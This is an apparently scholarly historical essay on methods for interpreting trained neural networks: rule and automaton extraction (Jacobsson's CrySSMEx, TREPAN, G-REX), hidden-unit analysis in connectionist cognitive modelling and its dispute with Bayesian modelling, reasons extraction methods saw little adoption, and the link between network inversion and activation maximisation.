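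Jacobsson replied to Kolen that anyone who extracts a finite automaton has already chosen the type of description, so the question is how closely the automaton approximates the network. Real data are also finite, so some finite automaton could always describe a network's behaviour on them, though perhaps not the most compact one. Blair and Pollack's non-regular networks support this view. An early, coarse automaton for set 2 already showed that the network rejects every string ending in 1.

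But this answer works only if someone measures how closely the automaton approximates the network, and Jacobsson found no study that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. He also left open how to tell whether a poor match comes from badly drawn cells or from a network that is not regular.

Kolen's objection therefore shows that extracting an automaton from a network does not prove that the network works like one. The search that Giles and colleagues used produces a deterministic automaton from any network. The objection does not affect their recovery of the ten-state grammar, which they could check against the original, or the automata that do not change as the cells shrink, such as those for sets 1, 4 and 6.

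The objection did not stop the research either. Jacobsson's survey includes at least eight new extraction methods or variants from 1994 to 2000, but only two from 2001 to 2004. The pattern for feedforward networks is similar. The 1993 paper probably did not cause a decline that began about seven years later.

### CrySSMEx

Jacobsson's own method, the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor (CrySSMEx), divides the network's state space into regions while building the machine. It starts with a coarse machine and uses its faults to decide where to divide the space next. Earlier methods usually divided the space first, often with a general-purpose algorithm that clustered nearby points, and minimised the machine at the end.

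CrySSMEx first records the network's state, input, output and next state at each step as it runs on its usual data. It then calculates how often each symbol leads from one region of the state space to another. It measures the uncertainty about the next region and output as entropy, which is zero if only one outcome occurs. For two outcomes, entropy is about 0.47 bits if they occur 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and 1 bit if they are equally common. CrySSMEx uses these values to select the most informative recorded states and splits regions to separate them. It also merges regions if the records show no difference in their behaviour. The process stops if the extracted machine becomes deterministic, and until then each round gives a usable approximation.

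Some regions may never have received a certain symbol, and CrySSMEx does not guess what would happen. Suppose that symbol b keeps the network in region 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise takes it to region 2, where b never occurred. If the machine starts in region 1, the probabilities after one b are 0.9 and 0.1. After a second b they are 0.81 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.9. The missing 0.1 is the probability that the machine has reached a situation the records do not cover. ("Substochastic" refers to probabilities that can add up to less than 1.)

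CrySSMEx also aims for fidelity instead of accuracy, so the machine it extracts should make the same mistakes as the network. Jacobsson compared a method that aims for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes a sick patient as if he were healthy. The disadvantage of relying on recorded data is that the machine describes the network only on inputs like those recorded, whereas the search that Giles and colleagues used tries every symbol in every state it finds.

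Jacobsson tested CrySSMEx on a network trained on a regular grammar, another trained on a context-free language, a very large network and a chaotic system. He reports that it worked on a wider range of problems than other methods, including high-dimensional and chaotic systems, for which earlier techniques did not seem feasible. For chaotic systems it produces approximate machines, so it does not refute Kolen's point that no finite set of cells captures them exactly. Jacobsson had no formal proof that his test for merging regions always works as intended, and relied on these experiments and some machines he had built by hand. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant to a network trained on a language prediction task, and reported that the extracted machines gave a detailed view of how the network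 operated.

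## Cognitive modelling and its use of hidden-unit analysis

Psychologists analysed hidden units to learn about people, so they needed more than a description that matched the network, which could be enough for an engineer. If a network learned a task from roughly the experience people have, made the mistakes they make and, when damaged, failed as people do after brain damage, psychologists could treat the way its hidden units coded the task as a hypothesis about how people code it. From the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether a trained network could support such a hypothesis.

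### What damaged networks explained

Research on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, shows what psychologists could gain from analysing trained networks. Patients confuse words that are close in meaning and also words that look alike, so someone shown "cat" might say "dog" or "cot". In 1991 Hinton and Shallice used damage to a single network to explain why the two kinds of error occur together, although they seem to require separate injuries. Plaut and Shallice then investigated which features of the network mattered to this result. According to Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), they varied the definition of the task, the architecture, the training procedure and the way of evaluating the network before and after damage, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. In every version, the units had learned to interact so that the meaning of each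 familiar word was a stable attractor, a pattern of activity to which the network returns from similar patterns.

One unit is enough to show how attractors can produce errors. Suppose its activation s changes at each step to the sigmoid of 8s − 4. Any starting value below 0.5 settles at about 0.02, which stands for one meaning, and any value above 0.5 settles at about 0.98, which stands for another. A word whose spelling first sets the unit to 0.45 ends at 0.02. If damage changes the constant from −4 to −3.5, the dividing line moves to about 0.37, and the same word ends at 0.99, a definite but wrong answer. In a network with many such units, similar meanings lie close together, so a small shift can turn "cat" into "dog". Similar spellings also tend to start the network from similar patterns, so the same shift can turn "cat" into "cot".

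Nobody could have worked out this explanation from the network's error rates, and it isn't a list of what each unit stands for. According to Goldsmith, modellers in such studies examined internal representations to find out how they contribute to behaviour that psychologists care about, not for their own sake. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, had already claimed that the approach gave psychologists new kinds of explanation for basic findings and unified accounts of findings that seemed unrelated or contradictory. Many philosophers liked networks because they were supposed to be more like brains than symbolic programs are, and *Connectionism Reconsidered* traces this other reason through their books.

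### Is a trained network a theory?

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks "should not be thought of as theories or simulations of theories", although they may help people to develop theories. A theory has to identify the factors that produce a behaviour. A network that reproduces the behaviour has many features, including its number of units, learning rate and starting weights, and its success does not show which of these matter. McCloskey therefore required that researchers be able to work out what produces a network's performance.

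Exclusive-or illustrates the difficulty because two networks can solve it with different pairs of hidden units. If people learned the same task, both networks would match them perfectly but would be rival accounts of how people do it. Someone who never examined the hidden units would not know that there were two accounts to choose between.

Others made the same complaint about particular fields. Forster's *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition* argued that showing that a network can perform a reading task is not enough without a detailed theory of how it does so. Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* (1998) counted every unit and connection as a theoretical entity. Green argued that traditional theories tie their unobservable entities fairly closely to observations, whereas a network has hundreds that are far removed from them,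 and many of its features are optional. According to Goldsmith, Green's remedy was for connectionists to use only principles known to be true of neurons.

Mark Seidenberg had answered this kind of objection in 1993, in the journal that published McCloskey's paper, using a distinction borrowed from Noam Chomsky. Descriptive theories summarise the data from a set of experiments and predict new results, while explanatory theories "appeal to a small set of concepts that are independently motivated". Seidenberg thought connectionist theories were explanatory because they combine general principles of learning and representation with the conditions of a particular task.

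His example was the network that he and McClelland had trained in 1989 to read words aloud. It had no stored list of words, and it used one process for regular words such as "mint", exceptions such as "pint" and invented words, where traditional accounts used two. It also linked the effect of a word's frequency to the effect of how consistently its spelling pattern is pronounced. Each practice trial on "mint" or "hint" changes weights that "pint" also uses, moving them in the wrong direction for "pint". If "pint" comes up often enough, its own trials make up for this, so inconsistent spelling should do most harm to rare words. Psychologists can test this prediction, and it does not refer to any individual unit.

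Goldsmith, replying to Green, added that scientists, not models, put forward theories. He saw a network as more like an experimental subject, whose essential properties the modeller has to infer and then set out as a theory in an article. This answers Green well, since Plaut and Shallice had shown how to separate essential features from optional ones by varying the design options. It answers McCloskey less well, because it concedes that the network alone is not the theory. Goldsmith also conceded that the computational principles of these networks were "not yet well understood" and that modellers could and should do much more to probe them.

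The objection therefore gave researchers a reason to analyse networks more. If a simulation contributes to psychology only once somebody can explain it, hidden-unit analysis is necessary. Michael Dawson's publications fit this reading. In 1994 he and Shamanski published a critically titled paper, *Connectionism, Confusion and Cognitive Science*. A year later he was one of five researchers who reported that the activations of hidden units, plotted case by case, fall into bands that people can interpret.

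But a psychologist who accepted the objection had to train a network, work out how it performed the task, and then argue that people perform it the same way. Any of these steps could fail, and the last required evidence from people, which analysing the network could not provide. If the resulting theory could be stated in a few sentences, a psychologist might also ask why it had to come from a network.

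### Stating the structure in advance

Bayesian modellers removed the second stage. The two schools set out their differences in a pair of articles in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, with *Probabilistic models of cognition* (Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, 2010) presenting the Bayesian side. A Bayesian model starts with a list of hypotheses a learner might consider, the probability of each before any evidence (the prior), and the probability of the evidence if each hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence.

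In a simple example, a child hears the new word "fep" applied to a toy dalmatian from a box of 50 toy dogs, 10 of which are dalmatians. The modeller allows two hypotheses, that "fep" means "dalmatian" and that it means "dog", and assumes beforehand that "dog" is ten times as likely. The modeller also assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the toys the word covers, so a given dalmatian has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked if the word means "dalmatian" and a 1 in 50 chance if it means "dog". One example raises the probability of "dalmatian" from 9 to 33 per cent, and three raise it to 93 per cent. If the speaker had named whatever toys were lying nearby, three dalmatians would fit both hypotheses equally well and the probability would stay at 9 per cent. According to Griffiths and colleagues, preschoolers and even infants do generalise more narrowly when someone has chosen the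 examples to illustrate the word.

This model has no hidden units to analyse, so psychologists study how people represent something by comparing models with different stated structures.

In an example given by Griffiths and colleagues, participants learned that three mammals, such as horses, cows and dolphins, had some property, and judged whether all mammals were likely to have it. A model that placed the animals on a branching tree matched these judgements better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. The two-dimensional model did better when the items were American cities and the property was that a kind of Native American artefact had been found nearby. Elman had looked for structure in his network's activations, whereas here the researchers proposed two structures and tested which better matched people's judgements.

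Their case against networks partly repeated McCloskey's. They called connectionist networks "opaque" and argued that someone who simulates a complex system and finds that it solves a cognitive problem will not necessarily know how or why it does. They also warned that small changes in how units process information or adjust their weights could make a large network behave very differently. Because most networks vastly simplified real neurons, a modeller could be committed to the wrong mechanism without noticing. In a Bayesian model, a wrong assumption is at least visible, and the modeller can change it and see what follows.

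Critics complained that Bayesian modellers had to specify the hypotheses in advance. Griffiths and colleagues replied that every model does this, using a multilayer network as their example. Each possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis, the training error corresponds to the likelihood, and the prior either treats all weights alike or favours small ones. Backpropagation searches for a hypothesis with a high probability. The argument is correct, but it shows that the transparency they valued comes from using hypotheses people can read, such as "tree" and "dalmatian", rather than from Bayes' rule. When each hypothesis is a setting of thousands of weights, a Bayesian would need hidden-unit analysis as much as anyone else.

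The approach also leaves open a question that connectionists had hoped to answer. Griffiths and colleagues worked at what the vision researcher David Marr called the computational level, which specifies the problem the mind solves. Below it are the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and steps used, and the hardware level. The researchers did not claim that people have trees in their heads or calculate with Bayes' rule. They thought the biggest challenge for theoretical neuroscience was to understand how the brain represents the structured knowledge over which it makes inferences, and they acknowledged that little was known about this.

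### Letting the structure develop

*Letting structure emerge* (2010), by McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues including Plaut and Seidenberg, was the companion article. It objected to treating the mind as if it chose one structure from a list, though it did not dispute that probability matters in cognition. It argued that real domains fit no structure exactly. A tree of animals puts birds, fish and mammals on separate branches, but predators in all three groups tend to share one set of properties, and their prey another. A tree has to ignore or distort this pattern, whereas a network's weights can approximate a tree, a different structure or a blend of the two.

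Their main example was a network that David Rumelhart and Peter Todd had devised and that Timothy Rogers and McClelland analysed in a 2004 book. Its input is an item and a context, such as "canary" and "can", and it has to turn on the correct completions, in this case "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". The item activates a hidden layer called the Representation layer, which feeds into a second hidden layer along with the context. Rogers and McClelland tracked how similar the items' activation patterns in the Representation layer were as training went on. The patterns first separated plants from animals, and only later separated kinds of animal and kinds of plant, roughly as children do.

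The network learns broad distinctions first roughly because they get more practice. Suppose there are only four items, a canary, a salmon, a rose and an oak. Training on any of them helps teach the network that animals move and plants do not, but only training on the canary and the salmon helps it tell flying from swimming. The same process explains an error. The network saw dogs more often than other animals, so "dog" was the most common animal name. Partway through training, when it had not yet separated the animals from one another, it tended to call a goat "dog". In the second hidden layer, similarity also depended on the context. When the context was "can", all the plants had similar patterns, because the only thing any of them can do is grow.

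This use of hidden-unit analysis to support a psychological claim is the strongest part of the connectionist case. McClelland and colleagues list other phenomena that the network reproduces, including the gradual loss of knowledge in semantic dementia, and remark that models at Marr's computational level had not addressed most of them. As with Elman's sentences, though, the designers had decided which items shared which properties, so the training data already contained much of the structure later found in the hidden units. The results show that a general learning procedure can extract such structure from examples in a realistic order, but not that children get examples this tidy.

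McClelland and colleagues also argued that mechanisms matter in their own right. In one experiment, people who had plenty of time used a causal story to make the inferences that probability theory recommends. People who had to respond very quickly to events with the same statistics seemed to learn by something more like gradual weight adjustment. The ideal solution is the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. Griffiths and colleagues answered, correctly, that their approach is consistent with different mechanisms for different demands, but then something other than the ideal solution has to explain the difference.

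Failures of networks had also been informative. A network with distributed representations loses much of what it knew if it has to learn new, inconsistent material quickly. In 1995 this led McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly to propose that the brain divides learning between the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the neocortex, which learns slowly. Someone working only at the computational level would have had no reason to expect this forgetting.

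Some disagreements between the two sides were about people rather than models. Griffiths and colleagues imagined a child who believes that dolphins are fish and hears from an adult that they are mammals. The child might change many inferences at once, which is easy in a model with an explicit hierarchy and hard in a network. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorise such a fact quickly, but that deep reorganisation of concepts takes years and coexists with the old, inconsistent beliefs. Experiments on people could settle this without any analysis of a network's hidden units.

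The connectionists' published reply covered their view of levels, human rationality and the abilities of their models. It did not address the criticism that networks are opaque. They could have pointed to their own analysis of the Representation layer, but it had taken considerable work on a small network.

### Did the cognitive motive fade?

Psychologists continued to analyse networks despite the objection that networks are not theories. In 1998 Goldsmith cited twelve works that describe or apply techniques for probing networks, five of them published after McCloskey's paper. He was defending the approach and had no reason to list abandoned methods, but the dates show that this work did not stop suddenly.

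The work also continued in the 2000s. Besides the book by Rogers and McClelland, Botvinick and Plaut trained a recurrent network on complex everyday behaviour and then damaged it. The network still produced stereotyped sequences of actions, but context and task had less influence over them, which suggested that such control need not belong to a special module in the frontal lobes. In a retrospective in *Cognitive Science*, Rogers and McClelland (2014) reviewed where the programme had made an impact and discussed its future relevance. However, they were part of the programme themselves, and their review does not show how many newcomers it attracted.

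The evidence that the motive weakened is indirect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people now use connectionist techniques very widely, although few call themselves connectionists. The entry treats this as a sign of success, and for the techniques it is. But the spread of the techniques is weak evidence about the cognitive motive, because a person can use a network to recognise speech without being interested in how people do. The loss of the label may be better evidence, because the label stood for a view of the mind.

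There is better evidence that a competitor to connectionism had developed. Of the 56 works that Griffiths and colleagues cite, 42 date from 2000 or later, and they cover word learning, causal reasoning, grammar and vision. Authors tend to cite recent work, so the proportion exaggerates the change, but many of these papers present Bayesian models of questions that connectionists had also tackled. A student who wanted to know how people organise concepts might well have trained a network and clustered its activations in 1990, but by 2010 could write down a tree and a space and test which better predicted people's answers.

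Most likely, established connectionists still had reasons to look inside trained networks, but hidden-unit analysis was no longer the obvious method for others who wanted to study mental representation. That would have slowed recruitment more than it reduced work already under way. Without counts of papers or doctoral students by approach, we can't say by how much.

### Cognitive science and large networks

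Since then the two schools have moved closer together. Griffiths et al. (2024) argue that neural networks and Bayesian models lie at different levels of analysis and complement each other. They also propose applying the Bayesian approach to artificial systems, and think it may be uniquely valuable for understanding large, opaque networks trained on proprietary data. This is a return to studying networks, but not necessarily their hidden units, since a Bayesian analysis can start from the problem a system solves and the answers it gives. A 2025 preprint listed among the publications of Griffiths's group, on how agents built from large language models can explore efficiently, also concerns behaviour. Thomas and McClelland (2025), in a handbook chapter, connect the older tradition to the new systems more directly. They present Elman's recurrent network as one of three foundational models of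 cognition and describe the innovations that led to deep networks.

The clearest call to look inside networks has come from computer science and engineering. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares methods that explain a network's outputs by its inputs to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimuli and responses and ignored mental states. It compares mechanistic interpretability to the cognitive psychology that replaced behaviourism in the 1960s. The order was less simple for neural networks, because Rumelhart, Elman and others were studying internal representations more than twenty years before deep learning researchers began to highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's answer.

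Davies and Khakzar also use Marr's levels, and their argument bears on the dispute of 2010. They point out that without some method of interpretation, we can describe a trained network at the algorithmic level only trivially, with lists of numbers as its representations and the arithmetic that runs from input to output as its algorithm. A fuller description requires finding out which properties the numbers represent, which they call semantic interpretation, and which operations the arithmetic carries out, which they call algorithmic interpretation. Elman's clustering of words is an example of semantic interpretation, and the account of how the weights cancel in Rumelhart's symmetry detector is an example of algorithmic interpretation.

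## Why results were not adopted and did not accumulate

A psychologist could analyse a network's hidden units once and write up the resulting theory. Engineers developed rule extraction as a tool, so its success depended on other people using it. From the late 1990s, several researchers who had developed extraction methods wrote that few people used them and that new papers seldom built on old ones.

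### The neglected criteria

Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, wrote that data miners did not commonly use neural networks, because the models were often incomprehensible and took a long time to train. They offered two remedies, rule extraction and algorithms that learn simple networks from the start, and argued that neural-network methods now belonged among data miners' tools.

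Two years later, Craven and Shavlik (1999) were less satisfied. In their working paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, they argued that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had not had the impact it should have had. New methods were still appearing as fast as ever, so they were describing a busy field with little influence outside it, not explaining a fall in activity.

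According to Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004), in *The Truth is in There*, the working paper lists five criteria for an extraction method, and most researchers had tested only comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy, neglecting scalability and generality. Scalability covers how much longer the method takes to run, and how much harder its rules become to read, as the network, the number of features and the training set grow. Thrun's program for the robot arm was fast enough but produced thousands of rules, so it would fail on readability.

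Generality is the degree to which a method works without special training or a particular network design. Towell and Shavlik's MofN method was not very general, because it depended on a network that started from written rules. Anyone who already had a working network would have had to build and train another one to use it.

Craven and Shavlik proposed that researchers should let users give up some fidelity in return for simpler rules, and should write programs that return the best rules found so far whenever a user stops them. They wanted methods general enough to work on models other than neural networks. According to Jacobsson, who repeated their practical advice in his thesis, they also urged researchers to publish their code and to find collaborators who already had networks they wanted to understand.

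Craven and Shavlik's proposals favored their own program, TREPAN, which was already general because it treats the network as a black box, and they had advertised how well it scaled. But TREPAN's record supports their advice. They put the program online, and by July 2000 anyone could download Unix and Windows versions with an example data set. Researchers in Portsmouth and Surrey later extended it to chemical data, where the aim is to predict a compound's effects from its structure, and reported advantages over C5, the successor to C4.5.

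In Sweden, Johansson and Niklasson used TREPAN in 2002 to predict the effect of car advertising. Its trees were more accurate on new data than those of a standard tree-growing program, but they were still too complicated for the people who had to make decisions from them. Johansson and Niklasson therefore worked with König to develop a replacement, G-REX, which uses genetic programming. It starts with a population of random candidate rules, scores each one on its agreement with the network minus a penalty for length, and repeatedly recombines and alters the best.

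That penalty gives users the control that Craven and Shavlik had asked for. Suppose one rule has 12 parts and agrees with the network on 95 of 100 cases, while another has four parts and agrees on 91. With a penalty of 0.25 per part, the long rule wins by 92 to 90. With a penalty of 1, the short rule wins by 87 to 83. Johansson and colleagues also extracted rules from boosted decision trees, which combine many trees into one classifier, so the model did not have to be a network. This line of work did accumulate, because the researchers took an existing program, found its weakness on a real problem and replaced it with something that met published criteria.

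### Good rules or faithful rules

To compare methods, researchers also had to agree on what counted as a good result. The usual criteria were fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency, from the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Consistency means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify new cases in the same way. Zhou argued in *Rule Extraction: Using Neural Networks or for Neural Networks?* (2004) that fidelity and accuracy can conflict, and that these criteria had confused two different tasks.

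The conflict arises whenever a network makes mistakes. Suppose a clinic should treat any patient who has at least two of fever, cough and rash. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 4 for each symptom and a bias of −6 gives the right answer for all eight combinations of symptoms. Now suppose training has produced a weight of 8 for fever instead. A patient with only a fever gives a total of 2 and an output of 0.88, so the network wrongly recommends treatment. It is still right about the other seven combinations. The table gives scores for three rules that someone might extract from this network.

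| Extracted rule: treat if the patient has | Correct answers | Same answer as the network |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three symptoms | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Fever, or both cough and rash | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Fever | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A doctor who wants a treatment rule should choose "at least two". Someone who wants to know why the network recommended treatment for a patient with only a fever needs "fever, or both cough and rash". The doctor's rule would mislead this person, because it implies that the network would not have recommended treatment. The table also shows that fidelity is a poor guide to accuracy. "Fever" and "at least two" match the network equally often, but "fever" is wrong about two combinations of symptoms, while "at least two" is wrong about none.

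Zhou argued that fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network gets a new case wrong, because the rules cannot both agree with the network and give the right answer. Several researchers, including Towell and Shavlik, had reported rules that were more accurate on new cases than the networks they came from. Making those rules perfectly faithful would have lowered their accuracy to that of the networks.

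Zhou therefore separated extraction "using" neural networks, which aims at accurate and readable rules, from extraction "for" neural networks, which aims at understanding how a network works. He proposed evaluating the first without fidelity and the second without accuracy. He considered accurate, readable rules the main goal. A researcher with that goal who can get equally accurate rules from a decision-tree program should use that program instead. Going through a network does not make the problem easier in principle either. Zhou cites Golea's result that extracting rules from a network and extracting them directly from data are both NP-hard in many cases.

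The proposal concerns how to judge finished rules, and fidelity is still useful while a program is searching for them. TREPAN generates cases whose right answers nobody knows, so it can only try to match the network's answers. But a single fidelity score is too coarse for people who want to understand a network. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules matched their networks on almost all cases except the ones the networks got wrong, which are the cases such people are most likely to ask about.

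The car-advertising study published in the same year shows how easily the two goals could be confused. Johansson and colleagues used 100 weeks of data for training and 50 for testing, and predicted a month ahead whether an unusually large share of people would mention a make of car first when interviewers asked about adverts. For Hyundai, the networks were right in 74 per cent of the test weeks and the extracted rules in 94 per cent. The rules must therefore have given a different answer from the networks in at least ten of the 50 weeks, so their fidelity was at most 80 per cent. Yet Johansson and colleagues wrote, under the heading of fidelity, that the rules performed very similarly to the networks. They did say that fidelity was not G-REX's main purpose, and across the four makes the accuracies were close, at 85 and 82 per cent. But rules can be about as accurate as a network while giving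 different answers in many weeks, and the results tables give no separate figure for fidelity.

Scores are hard to combine when papers pursue different goals under the same name. On the promoter task, TREPAN's extracted trees and Alexander and Mozer's single rule both classified 87.6 per cent of new cases correctly, but the networks behind them scored 90.6 and 94.2 per cent respectively. TREPAN lost 3 points and Alexander and Mozer's method lost 6.6, perhaps because one method extracted better or because one network was harder to summarise. Finding out would have required running both methods on the same networks.

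### New methods without comparisons

Jacobsson's 2005 review of rule extraction from recurrent networks was harsher, and he repeated its verdict in his 2006 thesis. He saw "no apparent common direction" in the research. Researchers mostly did not build new algorithms on earlier results, and progress towards more complex networks and tasks was very slow, if there was any. The only algorithm widely used in later work was the earliest, by Giles and colleagues. He thought some later algorithms might well be better, but there were almost no comparisons to show it.

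The way a network's activations are divided into regions can change the extracted automaton. Jacobsson counted eight techniques for this step, including regular grids and several kinds of clustering, and found no study that compared any of them for this purpose. Only one paper, which introduced a pedagogical method, experimentally compared different extraction techniques. Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke had also made a preliminary comparison of two ways to find a network's states, by trying every symbol and by recording the network on typical data.

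Comparing extraction algorithms fairly takes more work than proposing a new one. Jacobsson points out that the quality of the extracted rules depends on the network and the task as well as the algorithm, so researchers would have to test several algorithms under similar conditions. An author with a new algorithm could instead show that it worked on one small network. Most tasks were also easy, since they required only a yes-or-no answer about strings. Only three papers had extracted deterministic automata from networks that predict the next symbol, although prediction was a common use of recurrent networks.

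The methods also applied to fewer networks than they appeared to. Jacobsson lists seven implicit requirements that most of them placed on a network. For example, the network had to run in separate time steps, its whole state had to be visible, its weights could not change during extraction, and its inputs and outputs were preferably discrete symbols. Continuous inputs, such as a robot's sensor readings, would need to be converted first. Jacobsson suspected that he had missed other requirements. He reasoned that if extraction had been really successful, researchers would have tried it first when they developed a new kind of recurrent network, but they did not.

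He had a stake in this verdict, because the thesis presents his own algorithm, CrySSMEx, as an answer to it. But he was in a good position to know the literature, and his complaint rests partly on counts. He also went further than Zhou on goals, naming four: a model of the task, an explanation of the network, a check that it meets requirements, and a way to find errors that would lead to better network designs. He thought accuracy was the right measure for the first goal and fidelity for the others, and he wanted a single algorithm that would let users choose.

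Complaints about the research did accumulate. Jacobsson drew on Craven and Shavlik's working paper and noted Zhou's discussion of fidelity and accuracy. Johansson and colleagues organised their evaluation of G-REX around the same working paper. By the mid-2000s specialists broadly agreed on what was wrong. Getting many separate groups to do the comparisons was much harder, because the comparisons benefited everybody but took time away from each group's own methods.

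### Outside the data-mining tools

In 2010 Diederich and Tickle, who had co-written the 1995 survey, and Shlomo Geva wrote in *Quo Vadis?* that two decades of research had produced significant applications, but that data-mining tools generally did not include rule extraction from networks. They thought a significant commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. Thirteen years earlier, Craven and Shavlik had called for such methods to be included among data-mining tools.

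Rule extraction's absence from the tools matters because many analysts use whatever their software offers. In their car-advertising study, Johansson and colleagues compared G-REX with the default methods of Clementine, a commercial data-mining package, which for classification were single and boosted C5.0 decision trees. A Clementine user who wanted readable rules could get a tree directly from the data, whereas rule extraction would have required training a network, finding a separate program and converting the data for it. In the study this extra work was worthwhile, since G-REX's rules were right in 85 per cent of test weeks and single C5.0 trees in 62 per cent. However, the study covered only four makes of car over 50 weeks, and for Hyundai the C5.0 tree was right in only 34 per cent of test weeks, worse than guessing. The test weeks may have differed from the training weeks in a way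 that suited one method.

Diederich, Tickle and Geva named two obstacles, a lack of evaluation techniques in experiments and a lack of larger benchmark data sets. The 1995 survey had set out four criteria fifteen years earlier, but a list of criteria does not establish how to measure them. This problem is clearest for comprehensibility, which Zhou says is usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. By that measure, Diederich's short rule for finding an emotion in Gulf business news would score very well, although he could not be sure what it meant.

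Counting the conditions in extracted rules also ignores the person who has to read them. Diederich, Tickle and Geva therefore treated extraction as an interactive process that involves the user, and suggested borrowing evaluation methods from information retrieval. Researchers in that field test competing systems on shared collections of documents, using human judgements of which documents answer a query, but rule extraction had no equivalent. Systematic comparison came later, under the name of explainable artificial intelligence. In 2021 *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* placed the work in that field and listed rule extraction, method comparison and automatic ranking among its keywords.

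### People, students and workshops

Methods also spread through the people who know them, and several of those who had published on extraction at NIPS stopped working on it. Craven had moved to Carnegie Mellon University by the time he submitted his 1997 article with Shavlik, according to its manuscript. By July 2000 his TREPAN files were on the server of Wisconsin's biostatistics department. Two of TREPAN's four original test tasks involved DNA, so he seems to have pursued the application rather than the method. Mozer was by then organising a workshop on computational neuropsychology. Thrun and Shavlik also drop out of El Mekkaoui and colleagues' list.

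This evidence is only suggestive. Researchers in every field change subject, and addresses and publication lists don't show why. Determining whether these departures were unusual would require a comparison with another group, such as people who published on decision trees. The departures might also have been a result of poor adoption rather than a cause of it.

Other specialists stayed in the field. Giles was still publishing on extraction from recurrent networks in 2017. Setiono, the most prolific author on El Mekkaoui and colleagues' list, published work on credit risk with Baesens and others in *Management Science* in 2003. Diederich extended extraction to support vector machines, and in 2008 called extraction from neural networks a "now established area". That was a fair description, since the field had its own surveys, vocabulary and specialists, even if few outsiders used its methods.

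The field also trained new researchers, two of whom had links to the University of Skövde in Sweden. The university paid for Jacobsson's doctoral work and employed Niklasson, who developed G-REX with Johansson and König. Both doctoral projects produced new algorithms. Johansson reported in his thesis that G-REX's rules were significantly more accurate and compact than those of some well-known extraction algorithms, and he proposed it as the benchmark. Jacobsson was preparing to release CrySSMEx as open-source software when he submitted his thesis. So the advice of 1999 had reached at least some students, though releasing software did not guarantee that others would use it.

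Workshops continued too, but usually with a wider subject. In 2000 Diederich and two colleagues presented work on explaining networks at a Berlin workshop on combining connectionist and symbolic methods. In 2005 Jacobsson and Ziemke presented "Rethinking rule extraction from recurrent neural networks" at a workshop on neural-symbolic learning and reasoning. At these meetings, extraction researchers could talk to one another and to people who wanted to build logic into networks, but they were less likely to meet the engineers with trained networks whom Craven and Shavlik had wanted as collaborators.

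## Earlier techniques that reappeared in deep learning

Several techniques that became common in deep learning after 2009 resemble ones from the 1980s and 1990s. Judging whether researchers reinvented them requires comparing the computations, checking whether the later work cited the earlier work, and identifying what it added. If the computation is the same, a missing citation suggests reinvention, while a citation makes it an acknowledged revival. Techniques that share only a name or a general idea are merely similar. A missing citation doesn't prove ignorance, because people sometimes leave out work they know, but it does mean that readers couldn't have learned of the older technique from the newer paper.

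### Running a network backwards

Backpropagation can calculate how a network's error changes with its input, as well as with its weights. A program can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the network gives a chosen output. Williams described this procedure in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error* and ran a much simplified version of NETtalk backwards in an attempt to spell words from their sounds. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) recommended the method for examining trained networks and listed feature detection among its uses.

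Twenty years later, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what hidden units in the upper layers of a deep network respond to. They started from a random image and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised one unit's activation fastest, which they called activation maximisation. The two procedures are:

- **Inversion:** minimise E(x) = ½ Σₖ (yₖ(x) − tₖ)² by repeating x ← x − η ∂E/∂x
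- **Activation maximisation:** maximise a(x) while the length of x stays at ρ, by repeating x ← x + η ∂a/∂x and rescaling x to length ρ

Here x is the input, yₖ is an output, tₖ is its target, and η sets the size of each step. The unit's total input before the sigmoid is applied is a.

For a single sigmoid unit with a target of 1, inversion uses the derivative ∂E/∂x = −(1 − y) × y(1 − y) × ∂a/∂x. The factor multiplying ∂a/∂x is negative, so subtracting the derivative moves the input in the direction of ∂a/∂x, as activation maximisation does. The two procedures differ only in step size and rescaling.

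Rescaling the input to a fixed length changes the result. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 3 and 4 and a bias of −2.5. Inversion with a target output of 0.5 searches for any input that makes the weighted sum plus the bias zero. Starting from (0, 0), it reaches (0.3, 0.4), and starting from (1, 0), it reaches (0.94, −0.08). Activation maximisation with the input length fixed at 1 always ends at (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the weights and gives an output of 0.92. A unit in a higher layer may have several such peaks, so the starting point can affect the result of activation maximisation too.

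Erhan and colleagues called their method new "to the best of our knowledge" and cited no work on inversion. They added an experiment on networks with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of photographs. They ran the procedure from nine random starts for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. When they fed the picture found for each unit to the other units, those units mostly responded weakly. Some of the third-layer pictures looked like distorted digits, and others like corners. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels instead of 12 by 12, different starts led to different pictures. Linden and Kindermann had warned in 1989 that the result depends on the starting point.

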